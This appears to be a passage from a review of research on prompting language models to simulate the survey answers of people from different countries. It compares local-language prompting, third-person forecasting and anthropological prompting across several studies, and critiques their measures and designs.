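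Third-person forecasting beat role-play in all 13 combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 11 for Qwen and 7 for Claude. It closed about a fifth of the original gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, a tenth for Qwen and 6% for Claude. Gemini's figure may overstate its improvement, because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions in this condition, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4, and it refused most often in Arabic.

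Every prompt ended with the same answer-format instruction, under which an unsure model should choose the option closest to its own view. In the forecasting condition, this contradicts the task of giving the view of somebody from Egypt. Without that contradiction, the advantage of forecasting might have been larger.

Wedgwood and colleagues did not try the country prompts in English for the ten combinations in other languages, so their results don't show whether "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" works better in Arabic or in English. The results do show that in the local language, the prompt's framing matters more than the language itself.

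The gains were very uneven across topics. The ten questions on religion and science improved most. Third-person forecasting scored 0.187 on them for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen, and 0.175 for Gemini. They made up roughly a quarter of GPT-5.4's total gain, though they are only a tenth of the questionnaire. Questions about work and economic fairness came next for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, at 0.111 and 0.130. The individual questions that improved most were about belief in God and its importance, freedom versus security, the environment versus economic growth, and worry about war or terrorism.

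Predictions about trust in institutions and about democracy hardly improved, and Qwen's got slightly worse on both. Wedgwood and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's predictions about trust country by country. The model predicted far more trust in India than Indians report, and it missed that people in China report much more trust in their institutions than the world average. Corruption and the fairness of elections were also among the weak topics. A model can get religiosity in Jordan about right from general knowledge that appears in many texts, but predicting how much Indians trust their courts or police takes more specific knowledge.

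The same explanation fits the differences between countries. Forecasts for Jordan improved the most in three of the four models, and those for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also improved substantially. People in these countries answer several of the questions very differently from the models' default. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained between 0.010 and 0.025, while Qwen's forecasts were worse than its default answers. About a quarter of Qwen's answers for these three countries improved and 40% got worse. Where people already resemble the default, naming their country still changes the answers, and most of the changes make them worse.

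### Differences that come out too small

A model's answers may shift in the right direction but not far enough. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's data, people's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 0.59 times the mean across ten populations (the survey did not ask Egyptians this question). By the same measure, the models' answers varied by 0.10 when only the language changed, by 0.22 when both language and nationality changed, and by 0.29 when the nationality was given in English. For abortion, people's answers varied by 0.45 and the models' by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.18. Naming the country in English spread the models' answers most on both questions, but less than half as much as people's answers.

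Averaged over all the WVS questions, their models' answers varied about as much as people's, so the shortfall on values seems to be concentrated in contested moral questions. The shortfall on everyday behaviour is more general. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling measured it in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. It combined 15 kinds of behaviour, such as eating, arguing or kissing, with 10 situations, such as a party or a bus. People rated how appropriate each of the 150 combinations was, from −2.5 to 2.5.

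Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society. This is forecasting again, with the society always named. They then measured compression separately for each of the 150 scenarios:

compression ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages across societies

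A ratio of 1 means that the model's estimates for different societies lie as far apart as the survey's averages do. Suppose that three societies rate singing on a bus at −1, 0 and 1, and a model estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The ratio is 0.5, but the correlation between the estimates and the ratings is 1, because the model puts the societies in the right order and spaces them evenly, as the survey does. A different model could estimate 1, 0 and −1, which gives a ratio of 1 and a correlation of −1. Eriksson and colleagues therefore report both the ratio, for the size of the differences, and the correlation, for their pattern.

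The models did badly on both measures. Their average compression ratios were between 0.43 and 0.49, so they made societies look less than half as different as they are. The correlations across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. Correcting for random error in the survey and for the models' inconsistency raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Eriksson and colleagues first found the compression in GPT-5, then preregistered the prediction that the other three models would show it too.

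The models understated only the differences between societies. Within a single society, their estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 and were more spread out than people's ratings. The models can identify behavior that is out of place almost anywhere, and even exaggerate how far out of place it is, but they either lack or don't use information about which societies mind it more.

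Kissing and flirting were exceptions. GPT-5's correlations across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in these behaviours than in ones like reading a newspaper. This resembles Wedgwood and colleagues' results for religion and trust, but the explanation remains a guess because the study covered only 15 kinds of behaviour.

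Most of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples do not represent whole populations. This could make the models look worse than they are. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students in each society instead, its correlation with the students' answers rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### What the local language adds to a named society

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the task in the local language for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, still naming the society. This is the experiment on recent models most favourable to native-language prompting.

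| Model | Correlation across societies, English → local | Compression ratio, English → local | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.41 → 0.82 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 22% |

In English, Claude's compression ratio was 0.41, a shortfall of 0.59 from 1. Prompting in the local languages raised the ratio by 0.41, which removed 69% of the shortfall. For all four models, the local language brought both the size and the pattern of the differences closer to the survey, and the correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12.

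However, the average error of the estimates fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on the scale's five-point range, and for most of the models the margin of error includes zero improvement. Claude's estimates spread out the most, but its correlation rose the least and its error hardly changed, so much of the new variation must have been inaccurate.

Changing the prompt language can produce such variation even if the ratings reflect no knowledge of the culture. For example, a model might give higher ratings in Turkish than in German, whichever society the question is about. Rating Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German would then make the two look further apart than they did in English, and the compression ratio would rise. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages and in English.

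They also used a score that counts only variation in the right direction. For each scenario, they calculated how far each society's rating was above or below the average of the four, both in the survey and in the model's estimates, and fitted a line through the pairs. A slope of 0.4 would mean that the model's deviations are on average 0.4 times the survey's, and a slope of 1 would mean that the model recovers the real differences in full. Random variation doesn't change the slope on average.

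| Model | Compression ratio, English → own language | Slope, English → own language | Change in slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.28 | −0.07 (0.08) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.36 | 0.16 (0.16) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.00 (0.11) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.05 (0.05) |

Claude's estimates for the four societies moved nearly twice as far apart but became no more accurate. Something similar happened when all four questions were in Turkish, where the ratio rose to 0.74 and the slope fell to 0.24. Using Turkish was enough to spread out its estimates for Brazil and China as well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini improved, but by about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance.

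With four societies and 28 usable scenarios, this test could easily miss a modest benefit. In the larger comparison of 16 societies, the slope rose for all four models, by 0.07 to 0.12. So the local language probably does bring out some correct information about everyday norms. But the fall in compression by itself is poor evidence for that, and the 69% for Claude in particular should not be read as an improvement of that size. (Nor did any of the four models recover the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which share a language and used the same questionnaire.)

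Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) crossed countries and languages on a much larger scale in a study of values, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They told ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, to play an average person from one of 20 countries, and gave them the VSM in each of 20 languages. A simulated Thai, for example, answered in Thai, English, Chinese, Swahili and 16 other languages.

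Sukiennik and colleagues compared prompts in each country's own language with prompts in English, in Chinese and with the average over all twenty languages. They report that using the country's own language usually improved the match, with exceptions, but they also conclude that English does better across all the cultures than Chinese or any other language. Both can be true if English is the best single language to use for everyone and a country's own language is better still for that country. The advantage of local languages over English is hard to judge, however, because the paper presents the comparisons as charts without numbers. The models' origin complicates the comparison further, since the American models did better in English and Chinese than in other languages, while the Chinese models did slightly better in the others.

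The same experiment offers another view of compression. The models' scores for all 20 countries lay close together near the middle of the scale. A country like India, which is itself near the middle, therefore seems well matched by accident. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues use a ratio:

deviation ratio = distance between the country and the average of all countries ÷ distance between the model and the country

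A model that ignored the country in the prompt and always returned the average of all countries would score exactly 1. When playing people from each country, the models scored higher than that for only five: the United States with 1.99, Germany with 1.13, and Japan, India and Spain with 1.02 or 1.03. For the other fifteen, down to Bangladesh with 0.59, always guessing the average would have come closer. As with Luther and Brown, the distances depend on the choice of constants, so the exact position of the line at 1 is uncertain. That choice affects the ranking of the countries less than the absolute values, and the United States leads by a wide margin.

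### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments make different comparisons. When the prompt names no country, the local language helps a little or not at all. Luther and Brown found a gain of 15% for China, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found an average correlation of 0.10, and Wedgwood and colleagues found no consistent effect. These results are compatible, because the effect of the language depends on the model and the country, and Luther and Brown tested only one country that wasn't the models' default.

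The results conflict for prompts that already name the country. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that English worked as well as the local language or better, and so did Luther and Brown. Eriksson and colleagues found an advantage for the local language, as did Sukiennik and colleagues, though less clearly.

Progress between model generations doesn't seem to explain the mixed results, although the models of 2026 handle other languages better than those of 2024. Results differed even for the same model, GPT-5.4. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing the language alone barely affected how well its answers on values matched people's. Eriksson and colleagues, who tested everyday norms, found that changing the language raised its correlation by 0.12, the joint largest gain among their four models. In Luther and Brown's study, GPT-4.1 came close to China when prompted in Chinese, but the newer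 GPT-5 did not.

The topic of the questions probably matters more. English texts discuss at length how individualistic Americans are compared with the Chinese, and a model can use that information when an English prompt mentions China. Far fewer English texts explain how Greeks feel about people who sing on a bus. If a model has learned this at all, it may well have learned it from Greek texts. No experiment has yet tested the same models on both values and everyday norms with the same set of prompts, so this remains a hypothesis.

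The prompts also differed. Eriksson and colleagues asked for a prediction of an average rating, while the three VSM studies used questions about or on behalf of an average person, or simply requested a national perspective. Small changes of wording can have an effect comparable to that of changing the language. When Eriksson and colleagues asked in English how appropriate the behaviour was in the society, instead of what its people would say on average, GPT-5.4's correlation rose by 0.10. The rewording changed the other three models' correlations by less than 0.04, so using the local language still improved them more, though the two tests covered different sets of societies.

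The scores measure different things. A correlation across countries, which Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used, is unaffected by compression, so a model that puts eleven countries in the right order at a tenth of the real distances can get a perfect score. The same model would score low on directional alignment, because its answers would hardly have moved towards any population's. A distance score can improve even if the model doesn't distinguish between countries, because a language that moves all its answers towards the middle of the scale can bring them closer to a population's on average. The slope that Eriksson and colleagues used in their crossed test is the hardest of these scores to do well on by accident, and the local language had its least convincing results on that score.

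The newest models in these comparisons date from early 2026, and Eriksson and colleagues already had access to GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 when they edited their paper. JEV, which Asseri and Asseri tested, is more recent. When the prompt gave the respondent's nationality, JEV reproduced much less of the Saudi–American difference with Arabic questions than with English ones, so English with a nationality was clearly the better prompt for JEV.

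## Anthropological prompting: how the prompt is built and what its first test found

At the end of their study of matched Egyptians and Americans, AlKhamissi and colleagues added an anthropological prompt, which guides the model on how to work out what an Egyptian would say. A prompt that only names Egypt, in English or Arabic, doesn't give this guidance.

Anthropological prompting draws on ethnographic fieldwork, the main research method of cultural anthropology. Ethnographers spend a long time among the people they study and build relationships with them, so that they can analyse a way of life in depth and partly in its own terms. Mai AlKhamissi, one of the paper's four authors, is an anthropologist. The team wanted the model to "think" as if it had taken part in such fieldwork.

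The analogy is limited because ethnographers learn things from people that nobody had written down, while the prompt contains no information about Egypt beyond a persona. At best, it leads the model to use knowledge it already has and would otherwise have ignored. Three of the four authors have since become more critical of the approach. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) grants that such methods show promise in controlled settings, but objects that they keep the "flawed premise" that surveys or prompts can capture a culture. It favors having members of a community help decide what researchers ask and what counts as a good answer.

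### The prompt, part by part

The prompt opens with seven numbered points, each one or two sentences long. The first explains emic and etic perspectives, the different ways insiders and outsiders answer a question. One survey question concerns a system governed only by religious law, with no parties or elections. English texts contain plenty of foreign commentary on that subject, so a model might give the answer a foreign commentator would attribute to Egyptians. The first point could lead it to take into account how Egyptians themselves see the matter.

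The second point, cultural context, covers where people come from and live, what language they speak and who their relatives are. This context could affect answers about trust in strangers, for example. The third covers individual values and personal experience. The persona includes neither, so the model has to invent them. Invented experiences might make the answers as varied as real people's, but they would match the real respondent's experiences only by luck.

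The fourth point, socioeconomic background, should matter most for questions such as how much the respondent worries about losing a job. The persona already states the person's class and education, so this point only adds emphasis. The sixth point, space and time, likewise only emphasizes age and place.

The fifth point is cultural relativism, the principle that no culture is better than another. It goes back to the anthropologist Franz Boas, who argued in the early 20th century for understanding each culture on its own terms. Of the seven points, it is the most directly relevant to the models' Western bias. A model whose training favours democracy may avoid answering that a strong leader without a parliament is a good thing, even when it plays someone who might well say so. A reminder not to rank cultures could make this less likely.

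The last point in the prompt, nuance, is that people's answers depend on the exact phrasing of a question. This is true, but it could be misleading in this experiment, because the Egyptians never heard ChatGPT's phrasing of the questions.

The persona follows the seven points and is the same as in the ordinary prompt. (*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reused the prompt with only a nationality, which leaves the points on class and age with little to refer to.) Both prompts then tell the model that others will read its choice and that it should convince them this persona made it. This could encourage stereotypes, since the answer readers find most convincing for an Egyptian may not be the one most Egyptians give.

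Finally, the model has to give its reasoning, based on the framework, in "one coherent paragraph" and then type the number of one option on a new line. The ordinary prompt allowed only the number. The order matters because a language model generates each piece of text based on what comes before it, so reasoning can change the number only if it comes first. Asking for coherence may also affect the choice, because a paragraph is easier to make coherent if it builds towards one answer than if it weighs several.

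### An example from persona to answer

One question asks the married man of 46 from Fayoum, who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class, what he thinks about the way society is organised. He can answer that revolutionary action must change it radically (1), that reforms must improve it gradually (2), that it must be defended against all subversive forces (3), or that he doesn't know (4). The following answer is an invented illustration, not a model's recorded output.

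> This man was an adult during the revolution of 2011, so "revolutionary action" is a memory for him and not an abstract idea. He is well educated but sees himself as lower middle class, and he may feel that his education has not paid off. He is also married and could lose a good deal in another upheaval. Outsiders might expect him to demand radical change, but he is more likely to think about prices, schools and jobs. He would want things to improve without disorder.
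>
> 2

The memory of 2011 comes from the point on space and time, the disappointment from the one on socioeconomic background, and the contrast with outsiders from the one on emic and etic perspectives. But the same considerations could just as well have led to option 3, because if the man's memory of disorder outweighs his disappointment, he will want to defend society as it is. The seven points list what the model should consider but not how much each consideration should count, so the model still has to rely on its training for that.

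A persuasive paragraph also doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer. Option 2 is the moderate choice, and a model might have picked it without any reasoning. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested the related question of whether a model's written reasoning points to the answer it gives. They asked models to reason step by step and then predict how groups of Americans, such as liberals, answer opinion polls. A second model saw the question and the reasoning, but not the group or the answer, and had to infer the first model's answer. It succeeded for 95.7% of GPT-4.1's responses and 79.1% of those from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored only the final number, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-3.5's paragraphs supported its choices, or whether an anthropologist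 would have thought the paragraphs were good.

### The test on Egyptians

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the two prompts in English on GPT-3.5. They used the 303 Egyptian personas and the same 30 questions as before, but only one of the four paraphrases of each question. The last column of the table gives the average partial credit for answers that did not match the respondent's, calculated from the other two columns as (soft score − hard score) ÷ (1 − hard score).

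| Prompt | Soft score | Hard score | Average credit for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4834 | 0.2443 | 0.316 |
| Anthropological | 0.5102 | 0.2838 | 0.316 |

The anthropological prompt produced about four more exact matches per hundred cases. The remaining mismatches were, on average, as far off as before, so the soft score improved only because there were more exact matches. Even then, the model matched the respondent's answer less than three times in ten.

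The gain is also small relative to the number of questions. If all 30 counted equally, changing one question from wrong to right for every persona would raise the hard score by about 0.033, slightly less than the reported rise of 0.0395. The improvement could therefore be spread over many questions or come almost entirely from two or three. AlKhamissi and colleagues break the result down by social group but not by question, and they give no margin of error.

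They also don't state whether this test left out the cases in which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer. It probably did, because the ordinary English prompt had a soft score of 48.34 out of 100 in this test, much closer to its 47.08 in the main experiment without those cases than to its 52.69 with them. GPT-3.5's gain from Arabic shrank when those cases were included, so the gain from anthropological prompting might shrink as well.

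### More even scores across class and education

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 matched Egyptians of higher class and education better than others. The anthropological prompt raised the scores of the groups at the bottom and made the scores more even. One of AlKhamissi and colleagues' main aims was to improve the match with people who have little presence online.

However, the groups at the bottom are small. Of the 303 personas, 25 are lower class and 7 have a low level of education. Those 7 supply at most 210 answers, so a few unusual opinions among them could change the group's score noticeably.

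More even scores also don't show that the model got better at telling poorer Egyptians from richer ones. If the anthropological prompt moved every persona's answers towards religion and tradition, and poorer Egyptians hold such views more often, the match with them would improve the most even if the model ignored class. One could check this by swapping the personas among the Egyptians and scoring the answers again. If the model uses the details of a persona, its answers should match the person described better than another Egyptian.

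### What could have produced the gain

The two prompts that AlKhamissi and colleagues compare differ in three ways: the seven points, the paragraph of reasoning, and the number of responses used for each answer. Any of these could have raised the scores, though the paper presents the result as a success for reasoning grounded in anthropology.

Part of the anthropological prompt's gain could come from dropping the usual vote over five responses. GPT-3.5 answered the anthropological prompt only once, while the ordinary prompt's answers were decided by the vote. AlKhamissi and colleagues call this an apparent advantage for the ordinary prompt, but a vote only helps when the model's favourite option is the right one. Suppose the model picks option 2 with a probability of 60% and option 3 with 40%. If the respondent chose option 2, a single response matches 60% of the time and a vote over five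 responses matches 68% of the time. If the respondent chose option 3, the figures are 40% and 32%. The ordinary prompt's answers were wrong in three quarters of cases, so the vote may have lowered its score.

Reasoning could also have helped without any anthropology. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning shifted the values of all four models it tested. Among other changes, the models put more weight on conservation, which includes tradition, conformity and security. If reasoning had the same effect on GPT-3.5, any paragraph of reasoning would have moved its answers towards those of Egyptians, who are on average more traditional than the model's default. The same experiment found, though, that reasoning made models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical framings in the prompt, which would make it harder for a model to take account of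 a persona's class.

Other results suggest that reasoning does little for this kind of task. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares models' predictions with the distribution of human responses, more reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99 and lowered that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 40.80 to 39.46. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found similar match rates with survey respondents at low, medium and high reasoning settings. But these experiments varied the amount of reasoning in recent models. GPT-3.5 had no reasoning mode, and its answers went from a bare number to a full paragraph, which is a bigger change.

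How a model learned to reason seems to matter too. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models to predict the most common answers of American groups. Training on the answers alone gave an accuracy of 67.7% for Llama 3 8B and 69.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. Adding written reasoning to the training lowered it to 65.8% and 66.1%. Only reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that ended in the right answer, beat training on answers alone, with 72.3% and 70.2%. For models without this training, they tested only prompts that asked for reasoning, so their study lacks the same comparison that is missing for GPT-3.5.

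The closest evidence on the seven points comes from models that reason under every prompt, so only the prompt's content changes. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, gave three such models written descriptions of a country's norms before asking them questions from the World Values Survey, and averaged the results over 18 countries. When a model wrote the norms knowing only the country and the topic, the change in its score ranged from −0.03 to 0.85 points out of 100. When it first saw the most common answers to five other survey questions on the topic, the norms it wrote raised its score by 0.44 to 2.69 points. New information about a country therefore helped more than a restatement of what the model already knew.

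The seven points contain even less information than the first kind of norms because they don't mention any country, so they are less likely to account for much of GPT-3.5's gain. They still might, since a general reminder to think about class or to avoid ranking cultures may work differently from a list of facts.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The main comparison needs two prompts beyond those that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, and a third new prompt would serve as a placebo. All five should include the same persona, and the same number of responses per question should be collected for each.

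| Prompt | Points listed before the persona | Paragraph of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | No |
| Reasoning only | None | Yes |
| Framework only | The seven points | No |
| Anthropological | The seven points | Yes |
| Placebo | Seven points of similar length on another subject | Yes |

Comparing the ordinary prompt with the reasoning-only prompt would show how much reasoning adds by itself. Comparing the reasoning-only prompt with the anthropological prompt would show how much the seven points add when the model is already reasoning. If the placebo did as well as the anthropological prompt, the length of the text or the demand for structured thinking would explain the result better than the anthropological content. The framework-only prompt would show whether the seven points have any effect without a written paragraph.

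Repeating the test with the American personas would also help show whether the prompt improves the model's understanding of the people it plays. If it does, the model's answers should match Americans' answers at least as well as they do with the ordinary prompt. If the match with Egyptians improved while the match with Americans got worse, the prompt would probably be pushing all answers in one direction, regardless of persona.

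One could find out which of the seven points matter by removing them one at a time, but the original data are too few for that. If the points contributed equally and explained the whole gain, each would raise the hard score by about 0.6 out of 100, far too little to detect with 30 questions. Such a test would need many more of the survey's 259 questions and several countries. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that the prompt's framing still needs work, and that the prompt needs variations and versions in other languages.

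### Why the gain can't be ranked against the gain from Arabic

GPT-3.5 matched Egyptians more closely when prompted in Arabic, and also when given an anthropological prompt. These results don't show which technique worked better, because the two tests also differed in other ways. The scores in this table are out of 100.

| Change of prompt | Paraphrases per question | Responses per answer, before → after | Soft score | Hard score |
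|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Arabic, both ordinary | 4 | 5 → 5 | 47.08 → 50.15 (+3.07) | 23.42 → 28.56 (+5.14) |
| Ordinary → anthropological, both in English | 1 | 5 → 1 | 48.34 → 51.02 (+2.68) | 24.43 → 28.38 (+3.95) |

The ordinary English prompt is the baseline in both rows, with the same model, personas and voting rule. Its scores still differ by 1.26 points on the soft score and 1.01 on the hard score, apparently because one test used four paraphrases and the other used one. The gains from the two techniques differ by 0.39 points on the soft score and 1.19 on the hard score, so the choice of paraphrases had about as much effect as the difference between the techniques.

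GPT-3.5 was the most consistent of the four models across the four paraphrases of each question. It scored 84 out of 100 for consistency in English, which means that on average roughly one answer in eight differed from the model's most common answer to that question. The anthropological prompt added only four exact matches per hundred cases, so a single paraphrase per question is a weak basis for judging a gain of this size. Newer models are also sensitive to wording. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, asked 18 models to predict individual Americans' opinions on policy and found severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

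A fair comparison would test ordinary and anthropological prompts in both English and Arabic, using all four paraphrases and the same number of responses for each combination. The original test did not include an anthropological prompt in Arabic. Adding one would show whether the two gains add up or whether both techniques correct the same answers.

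## How anthropological prompting fares in later tests

Other researchers have since used the anthropological prompt on newer models and in more languages. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) gave it to GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1, in English and in the local language. They were studying how a model's apparent values depend on the form of its answer, and they used the prompt in every condition, so their results can't show whether it helps. The results do show how much scores obtained with the prompt can change because of the form of the answer alone.

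Kabir and colleagues asked models to answer the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map for Bangladesh, Germany and the United States. They used a single persona per country, a married, middle-class man under 50 with higher education, because the models in the Egyptian study had matched such people best. They then compared his answers with one correct answer per question for the whole country. An educated middle-class man is hardly typical of Bangladesh, so a model that answered exactly as he would could still lose points.

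Each model answered in four formats: choosing from the survey's options, choosing from the same options in reverse order, answering an open question with a clear stance, and answering the open question freely. GPT-4o then assigned the open answers to the survey's options, and its choices agreed with the researchers' in 95.7% of a sample of 200. The table gives the soft score followed by the hard score, both averaged over the five models using the published scores.

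| Answer format | Germany, in English | Germany, in German | Bangladesh, in English | United States, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey options | 69.2 / 44 | 63.4 / 34 | 72.8 / 52 | 58.6 / 34 |
| Options reversed | 70.9 / 34 | 70.5 / 36 | 72.9 / 44 | 55.1 / 28 |
| Open, clear stance | 60.4 / 28 | 71.9 / 32 | 77.6 / 46 | 68.8 / 38 |
| Open, free answer | 72.4 / 32 | 79.3 / 40 | 71.6 / 48 | 66.8 / 40 |

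Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely, but the averages only partly support this. Across the three countries in English, free answers had a higher soft score than answers chosen from the survey's options (70.3 compared with 66.8) but a lower hard score (40.0 compared with 43.3).

The hard score uses ten questions, so each answer is worth ten points. Asked in English, GPT-4o matched eight of the ten answers for Bangladesh when the options were in their usual order and four when they were reversed. The anthropological prompt had looked promising because of a gain of about four points out of 100 on Egyptians, measured with one ordering of the options.

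Whether the local language helped depended on the answer format. Prompting in German lowered the match with Germany for four of the five models when they chose from the survey's options, but raised it for four of the five when they answered freely. The same comparison isn't possible for Bengali, because the published scores for three of the four formats are identical to the English scores in the neighbouring columns, apparently through a copying error. In the one format that seems unaffected, the survey's options, Bengali lowered the average soft score from 72.8 to 68.4 and the hard score from 52 to 46.

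A second test used the Values Survey Module, and there the Bengali results are usable. The free answers for Bangladesh correlated positively with Hofstede's six scores in English for all five models, and negatively in Bengali for all five. Kabir and colleagues noticed that the models often gave few details or reasons in Bengali, and they attribute this to the scarcity of Bengali text. An anthropological prompt depends on the model writing a useful paragraph, so it may be least effective in the languages where people most need it. (As in Cao and colleagues' test, the correlations themselves depend on the choice of constants.)

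The models also matched Bangladesh better than the United States in all four formats, which is odd because Americans were much easier to match in the Egyptian study. This would fit the suspicion that the anthropological prompt pushes every answer towards tradition, whoever the persona is. However, the questions and models also differed, and only testing an ordinary prompt on the same questions could show whether the anthropological prompt is responsible.

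### The same personas with and without the framework

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) report the closest repeat of the original comparison in an appendix to *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*. They gave three small open models personas from China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom and asked 44 WVS questions about social values, norms and stereotypes. One prompt contained only the persona, another contained only the country, and a third combined the persona with the anthropological framework and a request for reasoning.

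Their accuracy measure is the same as the hard score. Their second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the mix of answers the model gives over all personas with the mix in the country's survey, and is 0 when the two are identical. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the divergence.

| Model | Persona | Country only | Persona and anthropological framework |
|---|---|---|---|
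| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6 / 0.601 | 32.7 / 0.602 | 30.4 / 0.569 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.1 / 0.482 | 39.2 / 0.536 | 34.2 / 0.556 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 / 0.608 | 31.0 / 0.623 | 22.6 / 0.660 |

The anthropological prompt lowered the accuracy of all three models, by about 10 points for Qwen and Mistral and by 1 point for Llama. For Qwen and Mistral, just naming the country worked better than the anthropological prompt on both measures.

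Llama's divergence improved, but its accuracy fell. Its answers as a group became more like the country's, but fewer of them matched the person being simulated. This could be because the model has to invent experiences for each persona, which makes the answers more varied but not more accurate.

The comparison has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used only 50 personas per country with the anthropological prompt and 1,000 with the others, because the reasoning took so long. The smaller sample makes the estimated mix of answers noisier, which tends to raise the divergence a little but doesn't bias the accuracy. They also compressed the models to save memory, and models of this size may stop following the requested format after writing a paragraph. The appendix doesn't report how often that happened. Still, the choice of 50 personas can't explain a fall as large as 10 points.

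Anthropological prompting was also 30 to 40 times slower per persona than the ordinary prompts. Llama needed six hours per country for the 50 personas with the anthropological prompt, and three to four hours for 1,000 personas with the ordinary ones. The difference matters because the attraction of prompting is that it takes few resources.

### Tasks other than surveys

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* used the prompt as a baseline for a training method, on tasks with right and wrong answers. It kept the prompt's seven points but always made the persona a married 50-year-old man with higher education and an upper-middle-class background, changing only his nationality. It compared the prompted model with the same model without any added prompt, so naming the nationality could account for some of the difference.

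In one set of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had to detect content such as hate speech, threats and spam in five languages. In the other, Qwen2.5 7B had to judge whether statements about customs in five countries were true. Scores are F1 out of 100, which is high only if the model finds most of the items it should and raises few false alarms. Each detection score is an average over two tasks in that language.

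| Language or country | Detection, no prompt → anthropological | Customs, no prompt → anthropological |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 → 56.3 | – |
| Bengali | 48.2 → 49.3 | – |
| Chinese / China | 30.0 → 27.6 | 36.1 → 25.0 |
| German / Germany | – | 30.3 → 20.0 |
| Korean / South Korea | – | 38.3 → 40.0 |
| Spanish / Spain | 48.4 → 52.6 | 58.3 → 45.0 |
| Turkish / Turkey | 44.1 → 57.4 | 47.8 → 27.8 |

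The prompt improved results on seven of the ten detection tasks but worsened them on four of the five sets of questions about customs. If the prompt brought out cultural knowledge, one would expect it to help more with the questions about customs, which test that knowledge most directly.

Some of the gains in detection probably have little to do with culture. The F1 score for Chinese spam detection rose from 43.3 to 55.3, but recognising a marketing message takes little cultural knowledge. The prompt may simply have made Llama more likely to flag messages. On the usual definition of F1, a model that called every message spam would have scored 65. The prompt had the opposite effect on Chinese gender bias detection, where the score fell from 16.7 to 0, so the model didn't correctly flag a single biased sentence.

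The two parts of the prompt also contradicted each other. The anthropological part called for a paragraph of reasoning, while the detection part called for only a 1 or a 0, with no explanation. If Llama followed the second instruction, the experiment tested the seven points without any reasoning.

The larger Llama 3.3 70B gained less. Its average for Arabic rose by 2 points, from 65.1 to 67.2, compared with 25 points for the 8B model. Its average for Bengali fell from 33.0 to 18.2 because its score for detecting threats dropped from 30.7 to 0. This 2024 model is the largest in these tests that has a baseline without the prompt.

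### Whether reasoning helps by itself

The original test could not separate the effect of the seven points from that of the paragraph of reasoning, and no later test compares the anthropological prompt with a plain instruction to think step by step. Some evidence does exist, however, on the effect of reasoning without the anthropology.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* gives some support to the suspicion that any paragraph of reasoning could have produced part of the gain on Egyptians. It includes GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is from the same family as the model in the Egyptian study. Plain step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-3.5-Turbo's values at only 9.2 degrees from the direct line to a human reference point. The direction was less consistent in models without instruction tuning. But the angle doesn't measure how far the values moved, and the reference point isn't Egyptian. Reasoning increased the weight given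 to achievement as well as tradition, so it introduces a bias of its own.

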